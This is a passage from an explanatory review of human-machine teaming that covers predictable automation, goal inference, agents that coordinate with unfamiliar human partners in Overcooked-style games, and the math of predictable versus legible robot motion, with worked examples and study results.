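The main remedy Klein, Woods and colleagues propose is for agents to make their targets, current state and upcoming actions obvious. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, similarly ask that users be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when necessary. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) turns such advice into design requirements. It lists both predictability and adaptability, so designers who follow it still have to reconcile the two.

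In the bottle calculation, the display removes all the uncertainty, which is the most a display can achieve. A cockpit display may achieve much less. During Sarter and Woods's simulated landing, the signal that guides the aircraft's descent failed, and the corresponding symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods didn't time the delays systematically, but the delays suggest that a display has to draw attention to a change as well as show it.

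Displays matter especially when adaptation hides a growing problem. *Ten Challenges* describes an autopilot that compensates for ice on one wing without alerting the crew. The aircraft seems to fly normally until the autopilot reaches its limits, when the crew may have to take over unprepared. An alarm with a fixed threshold often sounds too early or too late.

After an update, the most useful display would flag each answer that the new version gets wrong but the old one would have got right. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could predict these errors, but none worked for every task and update. A model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of how far the old and new models diverged improved the prediction more often on harder mathematics and programming.

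### Limiting what the machine may do

Klein, Woods and colleagues use "policy" to mean a rule that limits what an agent may do and that people can change without rewriting the agent's program. If a robot has eight equally likely actions, a policy that rules out six of them reduces its partner's uncertainty from 3 bits to 1. A policy can help even more if it rules out the actions that would disturb the partner. Someone who knows that the robot's arm will never cross the middle of the table can work on their own side without predicting which bottle it will take.

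The argument is sound within its scope, but Klein, Woods and colleagues support it only with reasoning, not an experiment. They also claim only that behavior becomes more predictable "with respect to the actions controlled by policy". That qualification matters for the flight management system, which automatically changes mode during a steep climb or descent to enforce a limit on airspeed. The limit makes the airspeed easier to predict, but this mode change was the surprise that pilots mentioned most often in their reports of uncommanded mode changes. A policy therefore has to make clear to the user what the machine will do when it reaches the limit.

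### Leaving the change to the user

Adaptation surprises people less when they start it themselves. In 2004, Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere compared fixed menus, menus that adapted automatically and menus that users could customise. People generally preferred the customisable menus, and the automatic menus weren't faster than either of the others.

For updates, the equivalent is to let people choose when to switch. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new AI models, recommends that companies keep established models available during a transition where possible. This seems sensible, but the study analysed what people wrote and didn't test whether having that choice helps them work better.

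Sheng and Lu tried a more automatic approach, in which a program sends risky questions back to the old model. This could prevent errors, but unless the user can see which model answered, it also adds a hidden variable that affects the system's behavior.

A drawback of user control is that people have to remember to use it. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and then forgot to activate the mode that would follow it. The trainees made nine such omissions, whereas the 14 experienced pilots made two. A system that changed mode automatically would have prevented these errors, but it might have caused the surprises that pilots had reported in the survey.

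### When adaptation is worth the surprise

Adaptation is worthwhile when its benefit exceeds the harm from the wrong expectations it causes. Gajos and colleagues' more accurate toolbar saved about 20 seconds per set of tasks, and a wrong expectation wasted only a glance, so accuracy mattered more than predictability. In Bansal and colleagues' game, the update earned a player who knew when to trust Marvin an extra 0.2 cents per object, and accepting a wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. One extra such mistake in every 80 objects would cancel the benefit.

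However, the cost of relearning is temporary, while the benefit lasts as long as the new version stays in use. If a player needed three mistakes to learn where the new Marvin goes wrong, they would lose 48 cents and take 240 objects to earn it back. The game ended 75 objects after the update, too soon to recover the loss. A player who continued for 1,000 objects would gain overall, unless Marvin was updated every 200 objects.

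## How machines anticipate people

The robot that clears the table also has to forecast what the person will do. If the person is reaching for the left-hand bottle, the robot should take the right-hand one, and it should choose before their hands meet. The robot observes the person's movement, infers where it is leading, chooses an action that fits, and revises the forecast as the person keeps moving.

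*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* tested this procedure in an online game. People shared five or six tasks with a virtual robot, clicking on a task to send a cartoon figure to it. Some tasks needed both partners at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. As the figure moved, the robot used Bayes' rule to update the probability that each task was the person's goal, assumed the most probable one was correct, and recalculated the fastest way to divide the remaining tasks.

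Each person also played with a robot that replanned only after the person had reached a task, and with one that kept to its original plan unless that became unworkable. Pairs finished sooner with the predictive robot, and people preferred it. For half the participants, the predictive robot learned the person's goal as soon as they clicked. For the other half, it had to infer the goal from movement, which made rounds longer and lowered its ratings, but it was still better than the robot that waited for the person to reach a task.

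The robot assumed that the person would do every task after the current one in the best possible order. People don't do this, but the robot replanned so quickly that its mistakes may not have mattered much.

### Ways to forecast a movement

The simplest forecast is that people will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. A hand moving at half a metre per second should be 25 centimetres further along after half a second. This constant-velocity forecast requires no knowledge of the person or their surroundings, but it fails if the hand is about to stop at a bottle 10 centimetres away.

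Goal inference handles that case because the robot has the bottles' locations. However, the robot can choose only among the goals it has been given. If the person reaches for a dropped fork and the only listed goals are the two bottles, the bottles' probabilities will still add up to 100 percent, and the robot may assign a high probability to one of them.

A robot can also learn to predict people from recordings of them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game and trained a neural network to choose the action a person would probably take in each situation. This technique, called behavior cloning, doesn't need a list of goals, but it can fail in situations the recordings don't cover. The cloned players sometimes kept walking into each other, so the researchers made them take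 a random action whenever they got stuck.

Anticipation also helps when people work beside a physical robot. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015), people did a shared task with a robot that planned its movements around theirs and with one that always took the shortest path. People finished 5.57 percent faster with the robot that planned around them. They and the robot moved at the same time 19.9 percent more, which probably explains why the work went faster even though the robot gave up its shortest paths. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3 percent and the person's by 2.96 percent. The partners also stayed 15.1 percent further apart, and people felt safer and more comfortable.

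### Conventions learned in self-play

Many game-playing agents learn through self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Agents trained this way have beaten human experts at Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that self-play works there because the players are opponents, so a person's unexpected mistake only helps the agent. When the players are partners, the same mistake hurts both. In their illustration, an agent makes a move that would earn the pair 8 points if the partner replied with the best move, but the partner chooses differently and they get 1.

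Even partners who make no mistakes can fail to coordinate when a task has several equally good solutions. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a red and a blue player who score only if they go to different squares, one at the top of a grid and one at the bottom. "Red goes up, blue goes down" works as well as the reverse. Once two copies of an agent trained together have settled on one convention, neither gains by trying the other. But if a red player from one training run meets a blue player from another, both may go up.

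Four players can divide four destinations among themselves, one each, in 24 ways. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that ordinary self-play agents in such a game scored 990 with their own copies but only 77 with agents from other training runs.

Agents can adopt conventions that would never occur to a person. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to play the cooperative card game Hanabi and used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

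### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Carroll and colleagues' cooking game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The game has five kitchens, each with different problems. In Cramped Room, for example, the cooks easily collide, while in Coordination Ring they have to agree on which way to walk around the kitchen.

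The researchers trained one agent through self-play, one with a population of other agents, and one with the cloned human player. Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the cloned human player scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens.

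The agents trained without a human model were often inflexible. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, they usually expected everyone to walk in one direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent waited at the top pot for soup while its partner was filling the bottom one.

The human model helped less with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learn to work around a rigid partner, which a cloned player can't do. *PopGen* (2026) shows what can happen with a partner that doesn't adapt. When a simulated partner served soup but never fetched onions, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot, so there was nothing to serve. An agent trained to work with more varied partners added about five onions per round.

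An agent that practises only with itself meets few of the situations that a stranger creates, and this, rather than incompatible conventions, may be the main cause of these failures. To test this, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, kept training agents with their own copies but started each practice round from a situation that had arisen between agents from different training runs. The gap between an agent's score with copies and its score with strangers shrank from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make and deliver soup alone, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring.

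Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the trouble. That explanation fits the Forced Coordination kitchen well. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, strangers' scores rose from 96 to 198, but more than half of the gap remained. Carroll and colleagues had seen agents stick to one direction in that kitchen, so unfamiliar situations and this inflexibility probably both matter there.

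### How far the gap has closed

Researchers have since tried to give agents more varied practice. Jha and colleagues used self-play, but in a vast range of computer-generated kitchens. They had 80 people play with these agents in two kitchens the agents had never seen. The agents outscored population-trained agents that had practised in those two kitchens. Agents trained with an earlier method, E3T, were not outscored; they had also practised in the test kitchens, with partners that sometimes moved at random. People nevertheless rated Jha and colleagues' agents more highly than the E3T agents and collided with them less. Jha and colleagues' agents tended to get out of the person's way, even when the person was playing badly, which may have lowered their scores.

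Kang and colleagues instead varied the practice partners, penalising them for entering certain states, such as standing in a particular place, so that they had to find other ways to do the task. In Coordination Ring, agents trained with these partners scored 333 with copies of themselves and 316 with strangers. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 287 and 41. In a study with 40 people, the agents trained with varied partners had the highest scores in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between AI agents, which Kang and colleagues attribute to differences in people's experience of the game.

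The most recent of these studies, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), varied both partners and kitchens. It also trained the agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. In tests with 73 people in two unfamiliar kitchens, the agent outscored agents trained with five other methods, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and pairs scored higher when its predictions were more accurate. Better prediction may have raised the scores, but skilled players may also be easier to predict.

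The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained simulated partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last onion needed, but with a poorly trained one, it walked to another pot where its onion would complete a soup.

In these small kitchens, the best agents may now be as good as an expert human partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. One agent, CoMeDi, scored slightly above the average that people achieved with an expert. Zhang and colleagues' agent outscored CoMeDi, but this comparison is indirect because it spans two studies with different players.

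The gap is wider when partners have to establish a convention as they go. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which some information is hidden from one or both cooks, and every method they tested struggled with many of them. A high score also doesn't mean an agent has understood what its partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with varied partners but still kept adding onions to a person's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

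### When both partners adapt

Prediction gets harder when each partner responds to a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose a person and a robot are both reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles. Each predicts that the other will carry on, so both switch to the left-hand bottle. If they respond the same way again, both will switch back, and they could keep switching indefinitely.

As a simple model, suppose that after each clash the person switches bottles with probability a and the robot independently switches with probability b. The clash ends if exactly one of them switches, which has the probability

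a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Two partners resolve a clash when exactly one of them switches. They never resolve it if both always switch, which makes them oscillate, or if neither ever does, which leaves them deadlocked. If each switches half the time, they have a 50 percent chance of resolving the clash at each attempt and need two attempts on average. If each switches 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to 18 percent, so two very accommodating partners can do worse than two moderately stubborn ones.

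The clash ends at once if one partner always switches and the other never does. People coped with the inflexible agents in Coordination Ring in roughly this way, although they had to do all the adapting.

Partners can also get stuck waiting for each other. *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated cars that had to merge into one lane. At first, the prediction model may forecast that one car will yield and the other will go ahead. If both slow down, the model starts to predict more hesitation from each, and each car responds to that prediction by hesitating. People who meet in a narrow hallway can get stuck in much the same way.

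Adaptation can also align partners' expectations. *Goal Inference* suggests that when the robot adjusts its plan to the person, the new plan is more likely to match what the person expected. The person's next action then tends to fit the plan, so the robot has less to correct.

### Moving as others expect

Chiva Gil and colleagues tried to make this kind of agreement more likely. Each of their vehicles uses its prediction model on itself as well as on the others, to estimate what they expect it to do. It then chooses a path that keeps the following sum low:

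task cost + λ × KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the vehicle's plan and p is the prediction, both written as probability distributions over positions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets how much predictability matters.

In the simplest case, q and p are bell curves along one line with the same standard deviation σ, and their centres are a distance d apart. The divergence is then d² / (2σ²). If σ is half a metre, a plan that departs from the prediction by half a metre has a divergence of 0.5, and one that departs by a metre has a divergence of 2. At λ = 2.5, the one-metre departure adds a penalty of 5, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the plan's other penalties by more than 5. Like Alice in the two-car convoy, the vehicle takes a somewhat worse route so that others can anticipate it.

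Without the penalty, the simulated cars deadlocked in 22 of 30 lane merges and 9 of 30 runs at a T-junction. With the penalty set at λ = 2.5 or λ = 5, they never deadlocked. The prediction model determined which car went first. In the lane merges, the joining car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do. In another test, robots at the corners of a square swapped places with the robot opposite. With the penalty, they revised their plans about three quarters less from one step to the next.

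Too much predictability can backfire if the observer's expectation is wrong. In one simulation, the observer initially gave a 70 percent probability to a goal that the robot wasn't pursuing. With λ at 20 or 40, the robot's movements confirmed this mistake, which increased the penalty for turning towards its real goal, and the robot never reached it. A legible movement would have corrected the observer's expectation.

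Chiva Gil and colleagues also placed a simulated car among recordings of human drivers. At one crossing, the car collided in 86.6 percent of runs without the penalty, in none at λ = 75, and in 23.3 percent at λ = 120. But the recorded drivers couldn't react to the car, so this experiment didn't test what happens when both sides adapt. The method also assumes that a vehicle can approximate what others expect. This is realistic for warehouse robots that share a prediction model, but a person's expectations may be quite different.

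## Robot motion that meets expectations and robot motion that reveals a goal

Most robots plan functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. That is enough for a welding arm in a cage. At a shared table, a collision-free path can leave a person unsure which bottle the robot is reaching for, or even make them expect the wrong one until the last moment.

Dragan and colleagues turned predictability and legibility into scores that a motion planner can calculate. Both scores depend on an assumption about what kind of movement the observer would consider efficient.

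### The path an observer expects

Write S for the position where the hand starts, G for a goal, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for a path. The cost C[ξ] measures how inefficient the path would seem to the observer, which may have little to do with the energy the robot uses. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost:

predictable path to G = arg min C[ξ], over all paths ξ from S to G

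Here "arg min" means the path for which the cost is smallest. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use a cost based on squared speed:

C[ξ] = ½ ∫ (speed)² dt

For a movement of fixed duration, this cost is lowest when the hand goes straight to the goal at a constant speed. If it covers one metre in two seconds at a steady half a metre per second, the cost is 0.25. If it covers the metre in the first second and then waits for the second one, the cost is 0.5.

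The formalism uses noisy rationality to give every other path a probability, with the strictness β absorbed into C:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C[ξ])

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, justifies this choice with the principle of maximum entropy. If we know only the average cost the observer expects the robot's path to have, then of all the probability distributions with that average, this one assumes the least about anything else. The predictability score of a path is exp(−C[ξ]), which is 1 for a path with zero cost and falls towards 0 as the cost rises.

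### From part of a path to a goal

To score legibility, the planner needs the probability that the observer assigns to each goal while the hand is still moving. Suppose the hand has reached a point Q, and write ξ(S→Q) for the path so far. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | ξ(S→Q)) ∝ P(ξ(S→Q) | G) × P(G)

Here P(G) is the prior. The likelihood, P(ξ(S→Q) | G), is the share of all the paths from S to G that begin with the observed movement, with each path weighted by its probability. If the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its parts, this share is

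exp(−C[ξ(S→Q)]) × (sum of exp(−C) over all paths from Q to G) / (sum of exp(−C) over all paths from S to G)

There are infinitely many such paths, so the sums are really integrals, and for an arm with seven joints they are expensive to compute. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore use Laplace's method, which estimates each integral from the cheapest path and the curvature of the cost around it. When the cost is quadratic, as the squared-speed cost is, the curvature contributes only a constant factor, which cancels. Write V_G(Q) for the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G. The result is

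P(G | ξ(S→Q)) = (1/Z) × exp(−C[ξ(S→Q)] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

With its exponents combined, the formula compares the cost so far plus the lowest cost of finishing with the cost of the lowest-cost path from the start, for each goal. The difference is the extra cost the robot must have incurred if that was its goal all along. The greater this extra cost, the less probable the goal, which is the principle of rational action again.

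### A worked example

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0). The true goal is at (1, 4) and the other goal is at (−1, 4), each 4.12 units from the start. The observer initially considers them equally likely. Let the cost be path length.

One path goes straight to the true goal. The other goes diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight up. The table compares them when each hand has risen one unit.

| | Straight path, at (0.25, 1) | Bent path, at (1, 1) |
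|---|---|---|
| Length so far | 1.03 | 1.41 |
| Shortest way to the true goal | 3.09 | 3.00 |
| Shortest way to the other goal | 3.25 | 3.61 |
| Extra length if the true goal is the target | 0 | 0.29 |
| Extra length if the other goal is the target | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the true goal | 0.54 | 0.65 |

On the straight path, the probability of the true goal is e^0 / (e^0 + e^−0.16), or 0.54, because the movement fits the true goal perfectly but fits the wrong goal almost as well. The bent path is a detour for both goals, but a much larger one for the wrong goal, so the probability of the true goal rises to e^−0.29 / (e^−0.29 + e^−0.90), or 0.65.

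The whole bent path is 4.41 units long, about 7 percent longer than the straight one. According to the model, an observer who knew the goal would consider the bent path about three quarters as likely as the straight one.

The comparison slightly favours the bent path because that hand has travelled further. After the same 1.41 units, the straight path would have raised the probability to 0.56, still well below 0.65.

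### Scoring the whole path

An observer benefits most from learning the goal early. The legibility score is therefore a weighted average of the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(G* | ξ(S→ξ(t))) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The integrals run from the start of the movement to its end at time T, ξ(t) is the position of the hand at time t, and f(t) is the weight given to that moment. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example, f(t) = T − t, so the weight falls steadily to zero and the first half of the movement gets three quarters of the total weight.

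If the hand moves at a constant speed, the straight path in the example scores 0.576 and the bent path 0.629. The difference is modest because on both paths the observer starts by giving the true goal a 50 percent probability, and the hand ends at that goal.

A planner that maximised this score alone would ignore the length of the detour. To discourage needless detours, it can subtract a penalty on cost:

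Legibility[ξ] − λ × C[ξ]

λ is the minimum gain in legibility required for each unit of added cost. The bent path scores 0.053 higher on legibility than the straight path, but its cost is 0.29 higher, so it is the better choice only if λ is below about 0.18.

Dragan and Srinivasa generate a legible path by gradient ascent, starting with the most predictable path and improving it in small steps. Each step shifts the points of the path in the direction that makes the true goal easier to reach relative to the others. When two goals are side by side, the path gradually bulges away from the wrong goal. Animators have long exaggerated movements for the same purpose, but here the exaggeration follows from improving the score, without being programmed in. The method can get stuck at a path that no small change improves, even when a very different path would be better, so its result may depend on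 the starting path.

### When the two properties coincide and when they conflict

The two properties coincide in scenes with a single goal and also when two goals lie in opposite directions. Suppose the true goal is four units to the right of the hand and the other is four units to the left. After the hand moves one unit straight to the right, the true goal is three units away and the other is five, which makes the true goal 88 percent probable. No other movement of the same length could make it more probable, because moving one unit can't bring the hand more than one unit closer to one goal or take it more than one unit further from the other.

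Predictability and legibility conflict when the best paths to different goals begin in nearly the same way. If the goals in the worked example were half as far apart, at (0.5, 4) and (−0.5, 4), following the straight path for a quarter of its length would raise the probability of the true goal to only 51 percent. The planner would then have to exaggerate the motion more to make the goal equally clear.

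Shrinking the whole scene has a similar effect. If every distance in the example were halved, the true goal would be only 57 percent probable when the hand reached the bend, instead of 65 percent, because a detour towards the wrong goal would add less distance. The robot therefore has to exaggerate more on a short reach, where it has less room to do so.

Exaggerating a motion doesn't always make an ambiguous goal clearer. If three bottles stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, swinging the hand to either side suggests one of the outer bottles. The straight path is then both the most predictable and the most legible, but the observer may still have to wait to see which bottle the robot is reaching for.

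Legibility can also conflict with other things people expect of a robot. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle and a penalty for coming close to it, the most predictable path stayed well away from it, but the legible path passed much closer because the obstacle was on the side away from the wrong goal.

### How people judged the two kinds of motion

Dragan and colleagues tested whether a path can be more legible but less predictable in practice, as it can in the formulas. They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The participants watched videos in which a dot, a human actor, or a two-armed mobile robot called HERB reached for one of two objects placed close together.

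For each character, the researchers designed one path with a higher predictability score and another with a higher legibility score. HERB's first path scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, and its second scored 0.42 and 0.67. HERB's elbow, fingers and timing were the same in both videos, so that only the path of the hand could affect the results. The researchers also cropped out the actor's head, since a glance would have revealed the goal.

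To measure predictability, they showed participants the character in its starting position, told them the goal, and asked them to imagine and draw the path they expected. Participants then watched both videos of that character and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined.

Different participants took the legibility test. Each watched one video without knowing the goal and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came.

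Overall, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to what they had expected (F(1, 310) = 21.88, p < .001). In the legibility test, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (F(1, 241) = 5.62, p = .019). Guessing at a random moment would have scored 2.5 on average.

Both effects were small. The type of path explained about 2 percent of the variation in each measure (η² = .02). The legibility scores of HERB's two paths differed by only 0.04, so a large effect would have been surprising.

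The legibility test treats everyone who answered wrongly as if they would never have corrected themselves. So Dragan and Srinivasa also estimated how likely participants were to be right at each moment, assuming that everyone starts with a 50 percent chance of being right and knows the answer by the end. The legible paths scored higher on this measure throughout, clearly for the dot and HERB but by less for the human actor. People who watched the actor were usually right, but they answered later, perhaps because even a slightly odd human movement made them hesitate.

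### What people expected of HERB

The predictability ratings differed between characters (F(2, 310) = 10.24, p < .001). The straight path was clearly more predictable for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa report the same for the actor, but they print a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028.

The prediction failed for HERB. People rated the supposedly legible path as matching their expectations at least as well as the supposedly predictable one. Their drawings help explain why. People mostly drew straight lines for the dot and the actor, but for HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew curves that resembled the legible path.

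The researchers then asked five people without a technical background how they expected HERB to reach for the object. All five described different paths or gave different reasons. Two expected the hand to come in from the right, one because it was large and would otherwise knock over the other object, and one because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, which would produce two straight segments. The fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

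The failure lay in the assumed cost, because the formula finds the path with the lowest C, but an observer with a different cost in mind will expect a different path. For the people who drew a curve, the curved path was both predictable and legible. HERB's curved path still helped people identify the goal, perhaps because a hand that moves away from one object suggests the other under many different ideas of efficiency.

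Some of these expectations came from unfamiliarity with the robot. In a further online study with 16 people, Dragan first showed them HERB reaching for an object in a different place. Afterwards, 70 percent said the straight path better matched what they expected. Dragan reports that this is significantly above chance (p = .0251), but if each person made one choice, at least 11 of 16 would choose the straight path by luck about one time in ten, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. An observer's viewpoint also affects what they see. Later planners try to learn an individual observer's expectations.

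### When exaggeration becomes confusing

When Dragan and Srinivasa let a planner maximise legibility without a penalty in a scene with two goals, the path kept bulging outwards and never settled. With the squared-speed cost, each further centimetre to the right multiplies the odds in favour of the right-hand goal by the same factor, so the planner can always improve its score by going further.

The formula allows this because it compares only the listed goals. The cost of the path so far, C[ξ(S→Q)], is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The formula can therefore give the right-hand goal a high probability after a huge detour, as long as the detour is an even worse route to the left-hand goal.

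A real observer might conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. If the hand in the worked example swings out to (3, 1) before turning towards the true goal, the whole path is 64 percent longer than the straight one. With two possible goals, the formula gives the true one a probability of 80 percent, compared with 65 percent at the gentler bend.

Suppose the observer also considers a third possibility, "something else", which is as likely beforehand as each of the two goals and gives every movement a relative likelihood of 0.1. At the gentle bend, the true goal has a probability of 60 percent and "something else" has 8 percent. At (3, 1), the true goal falls to 38 percent and "something else" rises to 53 percent. The wide swing therefore leaves the observer less sure of the true goal than the gentle bend does.

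Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy was to limit the cost of the path:

maximise Legibility[ξ], subject to C[ξ] ≤ B

They call the set of paths that satisfy this limit a trust region, because it is where they trust their model of the observer. The limit has no effect while the path's cost is below B. Once the path reaches the limit, each step follows the gradient of Legibility[ξ] − λC[ξ], with λ chosen to keep the path within it. The limit therefore works like the earlier penalty, except that the designer chooses how unpredictable the path may become instead of how much weight to give its cost.

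### Testing the limit with people

In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa tested how far a path can depart from what viewers expect before the exaggeration stops helping them identify the goal. They generated seven paths for a dot moving towards one of two goals. One was the most predictable path, and the others had cost limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people online, showed each person one slow 28-second video, and asked them to stop it once they were confident of the goal. After excluding incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check, they had 297 responses.

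The limit had a significant effect on the legibility score (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < .001) and explained about 20 percent of the variation, ten times as much as the type of path did in the earlier experiment. The effect was probably larger partly because people agree on how a simple dot should move, and partly because the exaggeration was stronger. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. The average score was highest at 40.

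The researchers expected scores to fall beyond 40, but they found no significant drop. With the widest swing, however, people tended either to guess near the beginning or to wait until the end, and hardly anyone stopped the video in the middle. An average of very early and very late answers can be fairly good even if the middle of the movement confused people.

They therefore showed another 90 people the first half of a path and asked for the goal, how confident they were, and whether the robot might be heading for neither goal. People were more often right, and more confident, with the limit of 40 than with either the predictable path or the limit of 320. Confidence differed significantly across the three paths (F(2, 84) = 3.64, p = .03). For the comparison between 40 and 320, the reported t(57) = 2.43 is inconsistent with the reported p = 0.45, which is probably a misprint for 0.045. The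 evidence for the "something else" explanation is much stronger, since people who saw the widest swing were much more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001).

These experiments support the existence of a limit but don't give designers a number to use, because the value of 40 comes from one scene, one dot and one way of calculating cost. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that a human character would need a tighter limit, since viewers easily lost confidence when the actor moved unusually. They suggest learning the limit from each user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is.

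### Letting a designer set the degree of legibility

More recent planners learn from example movements and make the degree of exaggeration adjustable. Several use diffusion models, which are neural networks that start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a plausible path remains.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) let the designer choose how clearly a robot's path reveals its goal, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the path is as legible as possible, at 0 it is supposed to be predictable, and at −1 it is deliberately ambiguous, which might be useful against an opponent. They generated a wide variety of curves and ranked them by how strongly the hand's positions favoured the true goal. They then trained one network to produce a path for any value on the scale and a second to turn that path into commands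 for the arm.

In simulated reaching tasks, raising the method's legibility setting steadily increased its legibility score. At the highest setting, it roughly matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that always aims for the most legible path. For one target in the three-dimensional task, the method scored 3.88 for keeping away from the wrong object, Legibility Diffuser scored 3.85, and an ordinary diffusion planner scored 3.05. All three reached the target every time.

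The middle of the dial is less convincing. A setting of 0 corresponds to the middle of the legibility ranking, which doesn't measure a path's cost. The middle-ranked path could also be the lowest-cost path if the examples bulge equally in both directions, but the method doesn't guarantee that it is.

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that selects a legible or an efficient path based on the scene. The planner defines an ellipse around the area between the hand and its target, and produces a legible path if another object lies inside it and an efficient path otherwise.

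In simulated reaches with well-separated objects, this planner scored 0.80 for efficiency, while Legibility Diffuser, which exaggerates its motion regardless of spacing, scored 0.31. When the objects were close together, it scored 0.70 for keeping its distance from the wrong one, compared with 0.89 for Legibility Diffuser and 0.52 for an ordinary diffusion planner. It also ran on a real arm, although each plan took about 5 seconds to compute, which is a long time for a partner waiting to see which bottle to take.

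Neither diffusion method has been tested with human observers. Shi and colleagues worked only in simulation, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues used the real arm as a demonstration. Human tests matter here because both methods rely on scores that reward a path for staying away from the wrong object, and Dragan and Srinivasa's widest swings would also have scored well. At its highest setting, Shi and colleagues' method might produce motion that makes people wonder what the robot is doing.

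Formulas can't yet fully replace human judgments of legibility. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared several ways of scoring legibility with people's judgments. The method that matched them best updates its score with live human feedback, which takes as much work as asking people directly. Among the methods that take less work, the paper recommends one by Bodden and colleagues that maps the robot's joint positions to a space of possible goals.

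Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, tested an adjustable method with people in a setting where the user chooses the goal. A person with limited movement steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. If the help is ambiguous, the person can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right object, so they keep steering when they could let go, or notice a mistake too late.

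Their planner scores one small action at a time, which is fast enough to respond to the joystick:

legibility of an action = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most easily confused goal)

In the worked example, a first step to (0.25, 1) would score 0.16 and one to (1, 1) would score 0.61. The planner adds λ times this score to a measure of progress towards the goal. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary assistance, and increasing it makes the movements clearer but less direct.

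Liu and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in a two-dimensional simulation and 15 people using a real arm. Compared with ordinary assistance, legible assistance helped people better understand which goal the robot had inferred and reduced their steering effort. The robot takes more control as it becomes more confident and the hand approaches the goal, so its signals are strongest late in the movement. Dragan and colleagues gave the most weight to the beginning of the movement, but their robot had its goal from the start. A robot still inferring the person's goal could exaggerate towards the wrong object if it signalled too soon.

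## Plans whose next steps or goals can be inferred

Legible motion shows the robot's partner which bottle the hand is heading for, but clearing a table takes more than one reach. If a bowl, a candle and three plates remain, the partner would like to know in what order the robot will take them, so that the two don't keep meeting at the same spot. The partner already knows the goal, an empty table, but has to infer the rest of the plan, which is a sequence of separate actions such as "take the bowl".

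People's expectations about plans are harder to model than their expectations about motion. Most people expect a hand to take a fairly short path, but when clearing a table, one person might start with the glasses because they break, while another starts with whatever is nearest.

### Explicable, predictable and legible plans

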